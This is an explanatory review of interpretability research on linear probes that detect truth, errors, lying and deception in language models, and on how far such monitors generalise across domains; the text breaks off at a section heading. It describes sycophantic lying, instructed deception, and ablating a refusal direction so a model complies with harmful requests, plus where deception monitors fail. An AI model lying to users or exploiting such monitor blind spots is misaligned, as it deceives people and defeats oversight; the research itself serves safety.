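# Which safety-relevant properties have domain-general internal representations in language models

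## What a shared internal representation is and how it is tested

A large language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, then revises that list step by step until it can predict the next token. Researchers can read these lists while the model runs, and they can often use a very simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the numbers alone whether a statement is true, whether the model's answer is wrong, or whether the model is lying. A probe takes little compute to run and doesn't rely on the model admitting anything in its output, which makes it attractive as a monitor, a detector that runs during deployment and flags cases for someone to review.

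Researchers train a probe on examples from a particular source, such as trivia questions or prompts that order the model to lie about capital cities. The lies and errors that matter in deployment will look different, so the practical question is whether a lie or error detector trained on one kind of case can be trusted on another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a detector can generalise beyond its training examples only if some consistent internal mechanism is at work whenever the model lies or deceives, and that whether one exists is an empirical question. By default, they expect each of the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have its own mechanism.

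Published results disagree about whether such representations are domain-general. *Rift* (2026) reports that, in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports deception-probe scores ranging across datasets from 0.984, which is nearly perfect, to 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Some of this disagreement is about the models, but much of it arises because authors test different properties or mean different things by "general".

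### Activations, directions and probes

A model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and usually written as h. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models that *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) examines, h has 3,584 entries, so each activation is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a layer and which tokens to use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the last token of the text, at a layer slightly less than halfway up the stack. Other researchers average the activations over all the tokens of an answer.

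A direction is a line in this space. The position of an activation along the line is a weighted sum of its entries:

score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

A linear probe is a set of weights w of this kind, together with a threshold above which the probe reports the property. There are two common ways to find the weights. The simpler one, difference of means, needs no training. Average the activations of the positive examples (true statements, for instance), average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

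w = μ₊ − μ₋

Logistic regression searches for the weights that best sort the training examples. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and an offset b, it minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term of the loss grows when the probe misclassifies an example. The second penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it, the feature adds noise to the truth score. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel this noise, which separates the training data better but means the weights no longer match the truth direction.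 The difference of means still points from the average representation of the false statements to that of the true ones.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted, so the probe carries information but with the wrong sign. AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, but a monitor needs one to decide what to flag, and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) depends on that choice.

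To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In 3,584 dimensions, two random directions rarely have a cosine more than 0.04 from zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two probes, though it sounds low, is far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

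Everything so far only observes the model. Two interventions change it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction r to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes whatever the activation has along that direction:

steering: h′ = h + αr

ablation: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) tests a refusal direction by removing it from a model's activations and by adding it. Removing it makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

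### Truth, error, uncertainty, lying, deception and refusal

Papers on probing often conflate distinct properties. A single example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?", is enough to show how most of them differ.

Truth is a property of a statement and doesn't depend on who wrote it. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false in a quiz, a novel or a model's reply. Marks and Tegmark study only plain statements like this, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and explicitly exclude question answering and deception.

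Correctness is a property of the model's own answer. For example, the model gets the question and wrongly answers "Sydney". Azizian and colleagues had models answer questions from seven datasets, used a language model to compare each answer with the reference answer, and trained probes on the resulting labels. They also call these probes "truthfulness" and "uncertainty" probes, without distinguishing between the terms.

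Uncertainty refers to how settled a model is on an answer. One model may reply "Sydney" every time, while another varies between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. Sadeghi and Becker measured this by drawing five extra answers to each question. They call a wrong answer a confident error if it appeared in at least four of the five samples, and an uncertain error if it appeared in at most two and no sample was correct. When they steered three models toward "unknown", 18 to 44 percentage points of the uncertain errors turned into "I don't know", compared with 2 to 5 points of the confident errors. An uncertainty detector may therefore be of little use against confident errors.

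*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it. It treats the model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. Suppose a model writes in a travel brochure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. This is an honest mistake if the model also answers "Sydney" under neutral questioning, but a lie if it answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally and writes "Sydney" because the client wants it. A true statement can also be a lie under this definition. If a model that believes the capital is Sydney writes "Canberra" to mislead someone, a perfect lie detector would flag the statement even though a perfect truth detector would classify it as true.

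Deception is broader than lying. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it to include concealing facts as well as fabricating them, to maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. For example, an assistant could lead a tourist to believe that Sydney is Australia's capital without saying anything false, by describing the parliament building in Sydney and never mentioning Canberra. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. A model can say something it knows to be false without any such aim, for instance in a story.

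Refusal is a behaviour, as when a model declines to help a user forge an Australian passport. Nothing in the exchange needs to be true, false or dishonest.

These distinctions matter because the properties usually occur together in ordinary training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a clear example. If a probe is trained only on contexts where the model is expected to answer truthfully, the true answer is also the expected answer in every example. The probe may track either one, and more data of the same kind won't show which. Only testing the probe in a context that calls for a false answer can distinguish them.

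### Four claims behind the word "domain-general"

Suppose the property is fixed. A domain is a set of examples that share a topic, task, format or motive, and the claim that a model represents the property "in a domain-general way" can still mean at least four things:

- Transfer: a probe trained in domain A works in domain B without retraining.
- Pooled fit: one probe, trained on examples from all the domains at once, works in all of them.
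- Alignment: the directions that researchers find separately in each domain point the same way.
- Common effect: steering along one direction, or ablating it, changes the model's behaviour in the same way in every domain.

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein make a related distinction between "uniformity" and "use" in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Uniformity requires that the same representation, decoded in the same way, work across domains. If truth lies along the same line everywhere but the sign flips from one topic to another, that counts as a different scheme. Use requires that the representation guide the model's output. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree, which is sensible because real models fall between having one direction for everything and a new one for each topic.

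None of the four claims implies the others. Even if a direction transfers from domain A to domain B, the property may have the opposite sign along that direction in a domain C, and then no single direction can fit all three. Transfer from A to B also does not guarantee transfer from B to A. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on uninstructed deception were nearly perfect on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception did less well on uninstructed deception. For steering, however, directions from instructed deception transferred better.

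A probe trained on several domains together can do well on all of them even when probes trained on some domains fail on others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B. These probes reached an AUROC of about 0.55, hardly better than guessing, on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including sycophantic lies.

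Alignment is only loosely tied to transfer. In the same experiments the cosine between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well one worked in the other's domain, and in those of Azizian and colleagues for 35%. (A version of the cosine that gives more weight to dimensions along which the test activations vary brought the first figure to 98%.)

A direction can have a common effect on the output across domains without detecting anything. For example, pushing the activations toward the output word "true" would make a model call any statement true, whatever the facts. Geometry is also inconclusive. Wollschläger and colleagues found that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other during interventions, because later layers mix them.

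### A worked example

A model with three-dimensional activations is enough to show how these claims differ. Within a domain, every true statement has activation v and every false one has activation −v, plus a little random noise.

In the first case, truth lies along (1,0,0) in domain A, (0,1,0) in B and (0,0,1) in C, so the cosine between any two of these directions is 0. A probe trained on A scores every statement in B as 0 apart from noise, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A difference-of-means probe trained on equal parts of A and B points along (1,1,0), up to scale. It scores a true statement from A as 1·1 + 1·0 + 0·0 = 1 and a false one as −1, and it gives the same two values on B. This probe separates true from false perfectly in both domains, even though they share no truth direction, because it combines two unrelated detectors. On C it scores every statement as 0, so it does no better than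 chance.

A probe that sums unrelated directions, one per domain, loses a little accuracy with each added domain, because each domain adds the noise of its own coordinate to the sum. If the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2, a probe that sums seven unrelated directions still has an AUROC of about 0.996 in each of its seven domains. With a hundred directions, the AUROC falls to about 0.76. A pooled probe that does well on half a dozen datasets is therefore weak evidence that the datasets share anything.

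Such a probe would be worse at steering than at detection. If a steering vector of fixed length combines seven directions, only 1/√7 of its length (about 0.38) lies along the direction that matters in any given domain. Ying and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most domain-specific truth directions slightly widened the gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers (by 0.05 on average), whereas steering along a direction fitted to all domains narrowed it by 0.07. They similarly suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones drive the output. However, dilution alone would predict a weak benefit rather than the slight harm they measured, which they attribute to the sycophancy component of the general direction.

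In the second case, truth lies along (1,0,1) in A and (0,1,1) in B, so the domains share the third coordinate. The cosine between these directions is 1/(√2·√2) = 0.5, a level at which Azizian and colleagues already call probes nearly orthogonal. Yet the probe from A gives 1·0 + 0·1 + 1·1 = 1 for a true statement in B and −1 for a false one. It transfers perfectly because the shared coordinate encodes truth in both domains, while the probe's first coordinate picks up only noise in B.

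A high cosine similarity between two probes does not guarantee that a probe trained in one domain will work in another. For example, a probe from domain A with weights (1,0,3) and a probe from domain B with weights (0,1,3) have a cosine similarity of 0.9. But if the third coordinate is constant in domain B, the probe from B can use only the second coordinate to separate the classes, and the probe from A gives that coordinate zero weight.

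### Leaving a whole domain out

Training a probe on several domains and testing it on a held-out domain distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the probe is trained on A and B together, then tested on a domain C where truth lies along (0,0,1). In the first case the pooled probe is (1,1,0), which is useless on C. In the second it is (1,1,2), which gives 2 for every true statement in C and −2 for every false one. Both probes are perfect on A and B, so scores on those domains can't reveal the difference.

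Domain generalisation researchers have long used this procedure, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) states it formally for collections of datasets. Given datasets D₁ to D_K, the procedure trains on all except Dᵢ, tests on Dᵢ, and repeats this for every i. The scores can differ considerably from those of ordinary cross-validation, which splits each dataset, so the probe trains on examples from every domain. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports both kinds of score for probes meant to detect the intent behind a text, using 29 datasets and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUROC was 0.998 with ordinary cross-validation, while the best probe design averaged 0.918 when whole datasets were left out.

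Results varied widely around that average. Accuracy at a fixed threshold had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the left-out datasets, against about 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation, so the choice of dataset mattered far more than the design of the probe. The three-number model shows one way a fixed threshold can fail. If all the activations of domain B shift by (5,0,0), the probe from A in the second case gives 6 and 4 where it gave 1 and −1. Its AUROC within B is still perfect, but a monitor with a threshold of 0 would flag every statement in B. Held-out AUROC can therefore overstate how well a monitor will work when its threshold has to be set before deployment.

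Azizian and colleagues ran the held-out test on correctness probes. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did almost as well as probes trained on each dataset alone, but a probe trained on six did substantially worse on the seventh, whichever one they left out. They also found that the all-dataset probe did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and read this as a sign that the seven were orthogonal. That inference is shaky, because seven probes that all pointed the same way would give the same result, so the drop on the left-out dataset is better evidence.

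Passing the test is stronger evidence of a shared representation when the left-out domain differs more from the training domains. In *Rift*, the lies about geography, science and history came from 12 facts per topic, and every domain used the same template. *Rift* notes that the probe may have learned surface features of that template. Changing only the topic is a much weaker test than changing the format or the reason for lying. A failure doesn't rule out a shared direction, because the probe may have instead relied on a confounder, a feature that correlates with the property in the training data and makes the examples easier to sort.

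A probe that classifies accurately in every left-out domain shows only that the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on its output. Marks and Tegmark trained a difference-of-means probe and a logistic-regression probe on LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

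In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of more specific features. They ranked these features by how closely they line up with the probe, and separately by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

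## Truth of statements

Researchers have probed for the truth of plain statements longer than for any other property in this area, partly because true and false sentences are easy to label. In most of this work, the model reads sentences that someone else wrote, so the results concern how it represents a claim and are only indirect evidence about lying.

### Early probes and the word "not"

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer of OPT-6.7b, average accuracy was 71%, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. With LLaMA 2 7B, the average was 83%. The same classifier trained on sentence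 representations from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached only 54%, so simple cues in the wording probably explain little of the result.

The sentences in this test covered varied topics, but almost all were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30B and added negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Classifiers trained on affirmative sentences got 81 to 83% of the original scientific facts right but only 37 to 41% of the negated ones. Adding the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in other sentences.

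A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting plausibility instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether the sentence reads "Paris is in France" or "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. They also trained probes on text that is neither true nor false, labelled by whether its last word was likely or unlikely. These plausibility probes could tell true from false on datasets where truth and probability coincide, but did worse than chance on some where they diverge. The probes trained on true and false statements did better, so they were detecting more than plausibility.

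To address this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites. If the training data contains both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", a probe that relies on plausibility is wrong half of the time. Accuracy on other datasets improved, mostly because the probes now worked on other negated sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a recheck of published probing results, tested whether wording alone could explain the improvement. A classifier that uses only short word sequences, trained on statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.50 on negated statements about the meaning of Spanish words, which is chance, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. Probes could transfer equally well across topics. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA 2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95%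 accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

The steering results need more caution. The direction from the plausibility probe, which detects truth poorly, shifted LLaMA-2-13B's classification of false Spanish statements by 0.70 on Marks and Tegmark's scale, almost as much as their truth direction for cities (0.77). They call this surprising but don't explain it. A likely explanation is that truth and plausibility are so strongly correlated in the Spanish dataset (r = 0.95) that steering along either direction has a similar effect there. Successful steering on one such dataset is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

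### A second direction that flips with negation

Marks and Tegmark also noticed that the geometry changes with depth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate in one direction, and their negations separate in the opposite direction. Some layers later the two directions are at right angles, and later still they align. Model size has a similar effect. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separate in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model both separate in a common direction.

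Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions account for the failure on negation. They model the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements on that topic and of that form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p, the polarity, is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false in the same way in both kinds of sentence. The polarity direction t_P reverses whenever "not" appears.

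For affirmative sentences, then, truth lies along t_G + t_P, and for negated ones it lies along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between these two truth directions is

cos = (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

When t_P is longer than t_G, the cosine is negative and a probe trained on affirmative sentences gets negated ones backwards, as Levinstein and Herrmann saw. The probe performs at chance on negated sentences when the lengths are equal and transfers to them when t_G is longer. If t_G grows relative to t_P as the model processes the sentence, the formula predicts the layer-to-layer rotation that Marks and Tegmark observed.

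One can build a detector by fitting both directions on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements and separating out t_G. A linear classifier from Bürger and colleagues reached 93.8% accuracy on a small test set of 52 scenarios in which a model generated lies itself. An online summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 79% for ordinary logistic regression on the same kind of scenario. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G on Qwen3-32B and applied it without refitting inside 15 versions of the model. AUROC on 200 held-out statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the direction typically caught only half of the cases it should have caught.

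These results don't settle whether t_G is a single feature. A reader of the online summary asked whether it might be a combination of narrower features, which could fail on a new kind of text such as French. The reply was that the experiments couldn't rule this out, but that results were good on unseen topics, unseen types of statement and the 52 scenarios. The equation assumes that "true" and "false" are opposite ends of one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this across 16 models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that the directions for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites, and were less opposed for the probe that generalised better.

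### Training on dozens of datasets

If a probe learns the wrong feature because its training set is narrow, a broader set might prevent this. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) assembled 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task, such as answering questions, summarising articles and completing stories. Each example pairs an input with a correct or an incorrect response. The incorrect responses came from multiple-choice options, swapped details, or GPT models asked to write convincing errors.

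A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. Those eight datasets belong to three tasks. When probes were trained on 41 datasets from 14 other tasks, accuracy on the eight rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means in LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Asking the model whether each response was correct gave 65%. In Mistral-7B the difference of means reached 77%. The number of training examples mattered much less than their variety, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

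A sum of unrelated, task-specific directions would score about 50% on a task left out of training, so 70% is evidence that the tasks share something. How much they appear to share depends on the probe. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets themselves, the difference of means improved by one point, to 72%, while logistic regression improved by ten, to 79%. The difference of means apparently finds much the same direction either way, while logistic regression also picks up information that is useful only for a particular dataset or task. These probes read the joined outputs of selected attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from several layers, so the "hyperplane" is a direction in a larger space than that of a single layer's activations.

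### How layer, difficulty and instructions change the result

All these experiments fix the layer or layers in advance. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe at every layer and varied how much work it takes to check a statement. They studied four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama and Gemma families. Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The nine tasks consist of statements like these:

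| Task | What checking the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Rome is in Italy. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Rome is not in Peru. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Rome is in Italy and Lima is in Peru. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Milan. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo. |
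| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy and 1 in Peru: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo, Delhi. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

For F0 to F3, probes trained and tested on the same task became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, and by layer 4 for F0. For the arithmetic tasks and for F4 and F5, truth became readable only in much later layers. A probe for single-operation arithmetic had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12. F3 behaves like the simple factual tasks even though it mentions a count, presumably because the model can check the two cities one by one without counting.

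A probe with a perfect score in an early layer could still fail on negated statements. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe trained on F0 had an AUROC near 0 on F1, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled negation well. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation in the activations that the general direction t_G and the polarity direction t_P each explain at each layer. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity direction's share was falling.

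These fractions fit the formula for the cosine reasonably well. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and the explained variation is proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about −0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and positive after that. Layer 12 is the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. This narrows the earlier claim but doesn't undermine the general direction, which persists.

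The choice of layer can't fully explain the results on negation, however. Levinstein and Herrmann used activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model and still got inverted results. They used an older model, nonlinear classifiers and more varied sentences, and the two sets of experiments don't show which of these differences matters.

Difficulty also limited how well probes transferred. At layer 25, probes trained on F0 transferred well to F1 and F2 but poorly to F4 and F5. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. When Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list, the scores of probes trained and tested on F4 fell mostly between two cities and three, which suggests that the need to count causes the drop. Results for arithmetic were similar, with a probe trained on A2 scoring below 0.65 on A3.

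Yet the probe trained on single-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple factual tasks, although arithmetic and facts about cities have almost nothing in common on the surface. In this model, at least, how well a probe transfers depends less on subject matter than on whether the model can check the statements more or less directly or has to keep track of intermediate results.

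The hard tasks give less clear evidence about shared representation, partly because Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could answer them. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) while reading it, it can't represent whether a statement about the result is true, so a low AUROC on A3 is no evidence of a separate truth direction for arithmetic. F4 is more informative, because the score of 0.82 means that the activations contain information about the correct answer that the F3 direction misses. That information could still be a task-specific cue, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. Length is another possible confound, because harder statements are also longer.

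Their last experiment compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For F0 to F2, the truth directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles in early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy when applied to the prompts with the question, sharply in some layers for F0 and F1 and consistently for F3 to F5. The arithmetic probes degraded but didn't collapse. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. Asking a question also made arithmetic probes better on simple facts, raising the average AUROC for A1 from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, the clearest improvement was instead in transfer from the counting tasks to simple facts.

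The full change in geometry required both the question and "Answer:". When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions were again close to those for bare statements. A prompt that opened with a meaningless phrase and ended in "Answer:" moved the directions less and didn't improve transfer. With both parts present, the model plausibly prepares its reply at the last token. Marks and Tegmark had found something similar by swapping activations between prompts. One group of influential activations sat at the end of the statement, and another, at the end of the whole prompt, already encoded the model's "true" or "false". A probe on the last token may therefore detect a judgement about the statement when the statement appears alone, and a forthcoming answer when the prompt includes both parts.

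Other kinds of added text also change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle layers. Adding context also generally increased the separation between true and false statements.

### Five types of truth and two exceptions

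Poulis and colleagues used only statements about cities and arithmetic, while Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth and the reason for saying something false. Their five basic types are definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical (facts about the world), logical (statements that follow by inference), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical, where the model's reply calls an action wrong or not wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types. It made statements false by inserting "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong detail, so that no single cue would identify the false ones.

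They added two sets in which the speaker's situation doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. For the sycophantic set, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert who states an answer. An example counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer to agree with the expert, which Llama-3.3-70B did 8.5% of the time. The matching honest example uses the same question and biography, but the expert favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement.

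The expectation-inverted set puts an instruction to play a dishonest person before Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, so the user expects falsehoods. Ying and colleagues label the true sentences as lies because they go against that expectation. This use of "lie" is unusual, but it separates whether a sentence is true from whether it follows the instruction.

Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.95 within each set. They transferred well among the five basic types, reaching 0.99 between definitional and empirical truth. On both sycophantic lies and the expectation-inverted set, AUROC was about 0.55, which is near chance.

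On the inverted set, a probe that tracked only factual truth would score close to 0, since the labels are reversed, and a probe that tracked only compliance with the user's expectation would score close to 1. The observed score rules out both explanations, so the probes evidently respond to some mixture of the two, or to something that the role-play instruction disrupts. Transfer in the other direction gave 0.28, so a probe trained on the inverted set carries some information about factual truth, with the sign reversed.

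### Comparing directions by their effect on the data

Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine gives a poor account of these patterns, because it treats all dimensions alike. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions at each layer, but almost all of the variation in their data lies in fewer than 200. Two probes can disagree wildly about the rest without it affecting a single classification. The Mahalanobis cosine, named after the statistician who introduced the underlying distance, corrects for this by weighting with Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain:

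cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) seem nearly opposite, because their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8. But if the first coordinate has variance 1 in the test data, the second has variance 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the cosine weighted by these variances is (1 − 9 × 0.01) / (1 + 9 × 0.01), or about 0.83. The probes will rank most examples alike because their weights differ only on the second coordinate, which barely varies.

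Weighting the cosine in this way raised its fit to transfer from an R² of 0.56 to 0.98. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.957 for every kind, while the ordinary cosine had an R² between 0.012 and 0.553. A low ordinary cosine, such as those Azizian and colleagues reported between tasks, is therefore poor evidence that two probes have nothing in common.

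The fit of 0.98 is largely expected, though, because the weighted cosine is close to a second measurement of transfer. The term w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test examples, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. The probe trained in the test domain is almost perfect there, so another probe is bound to do well if its scores correlate strongly with that probe's, and will usually do badly if they don't. The weighted cosine also can't be used to predict how a probe will do in a new domain before anyone has labelled data there, because computing it requires a probe trained in that domain.

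### Is the pooled probe a shared direction?

The pooled probe succeeds on every set, including the two exceptions. Ying and colleagues conclude that domain-general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails. But as the three-number example showed, a sum of unrelated directions would also succeed, and they concede that their probe's direction may be such a sum. Their case for shared directions therefore depends on the other experiments.

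One of these is stratified INLP. The name comes from iterative nullspace projection, a method that removes information from activations one direction at a time. It works in two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. This gives a series of "general" directions at right angles to one another. The same procedure then removes directions shared by smaller groups of domains.
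2. With those directions gone, repeat the procedure within each domain separately. This gives "specific" directions.

The first general direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. The specific directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance in most others. The paper's main text lists 14 shared directions removed before the second stage, but a figure in the appendix gives 21.

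The second stage is good evidence that domain-specific directions exist, but the first stage is weaker evidence for general ones. Suppose that three domains each have their own truth direction, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The first pooled probe is (1,1,1). Any later probe must be at right angles to it, so its three weights must add up to zero and can't all be positive, which means it would fail in at least one domain. Five successful probes in a row therefore show that each domain separates true from false along several dimensions, but not that the domains share those dimensions. If each domain had five directions of its own, five pooled probes could succeed by each summing one direction from every domain. INLP can also find the same information twice, because logistic regression tilts away from the difference of means, so removing the probe's direction leaves part of that difference for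 the next probe.

The other experiment uses LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which makes a single, minimal change to the activations so that no linear probe can distinguish true from false in a chosen domain. INLP, by contrast, removes one probe direction at a time. Ying and colleagues erased one of the basic truth types, trained new probes on all the domains and tested each probe on every domain. In the erased domain, AUROC fell to 0.5. Probes for the other domains remained almost perfect on their own domains, so each of these domains contains truth information that doesn't depend on what the erased one uses. However, transfer between them became inconsistent, with some pairs still working and others failing completely, depending on which type had been erased.

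A natural interpretation is that the failing pairs had relied on directions they shared with the erased domain. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which every possible group of domains can have its own shared subspace, and the best fit gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains. The model assumes that AUROC above chance adds up across subspaces, which can only be approximate because AUROC can't exceed 1. Ying and colleagues object to earlier work on the grounds that a failure to transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction, and the same objection applies to the probes they trained after erasure.

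The best evidence that the five basic types of statement share a representation of truth is that a probe trained only on definitions has an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. A sum of separate detectors for each type cannot explain this result, because the probe saw no empirical facts in training. The erasure experiments show that the sharing is partial and that each type also has truth directions of its own.

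The sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets lack this support. Only the pooled probe links them closely to the rest, and it was trained on both. A direct test would be to train a probe on every other domain and test it on sycophancy alone. The closest available result is that, in the chat models, probes trained on the basic truth types do little better than chance on sycophantic lies. The simplest explanation for these two sets is still that the pooled probe adds together separate directions.

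### What chat training changes

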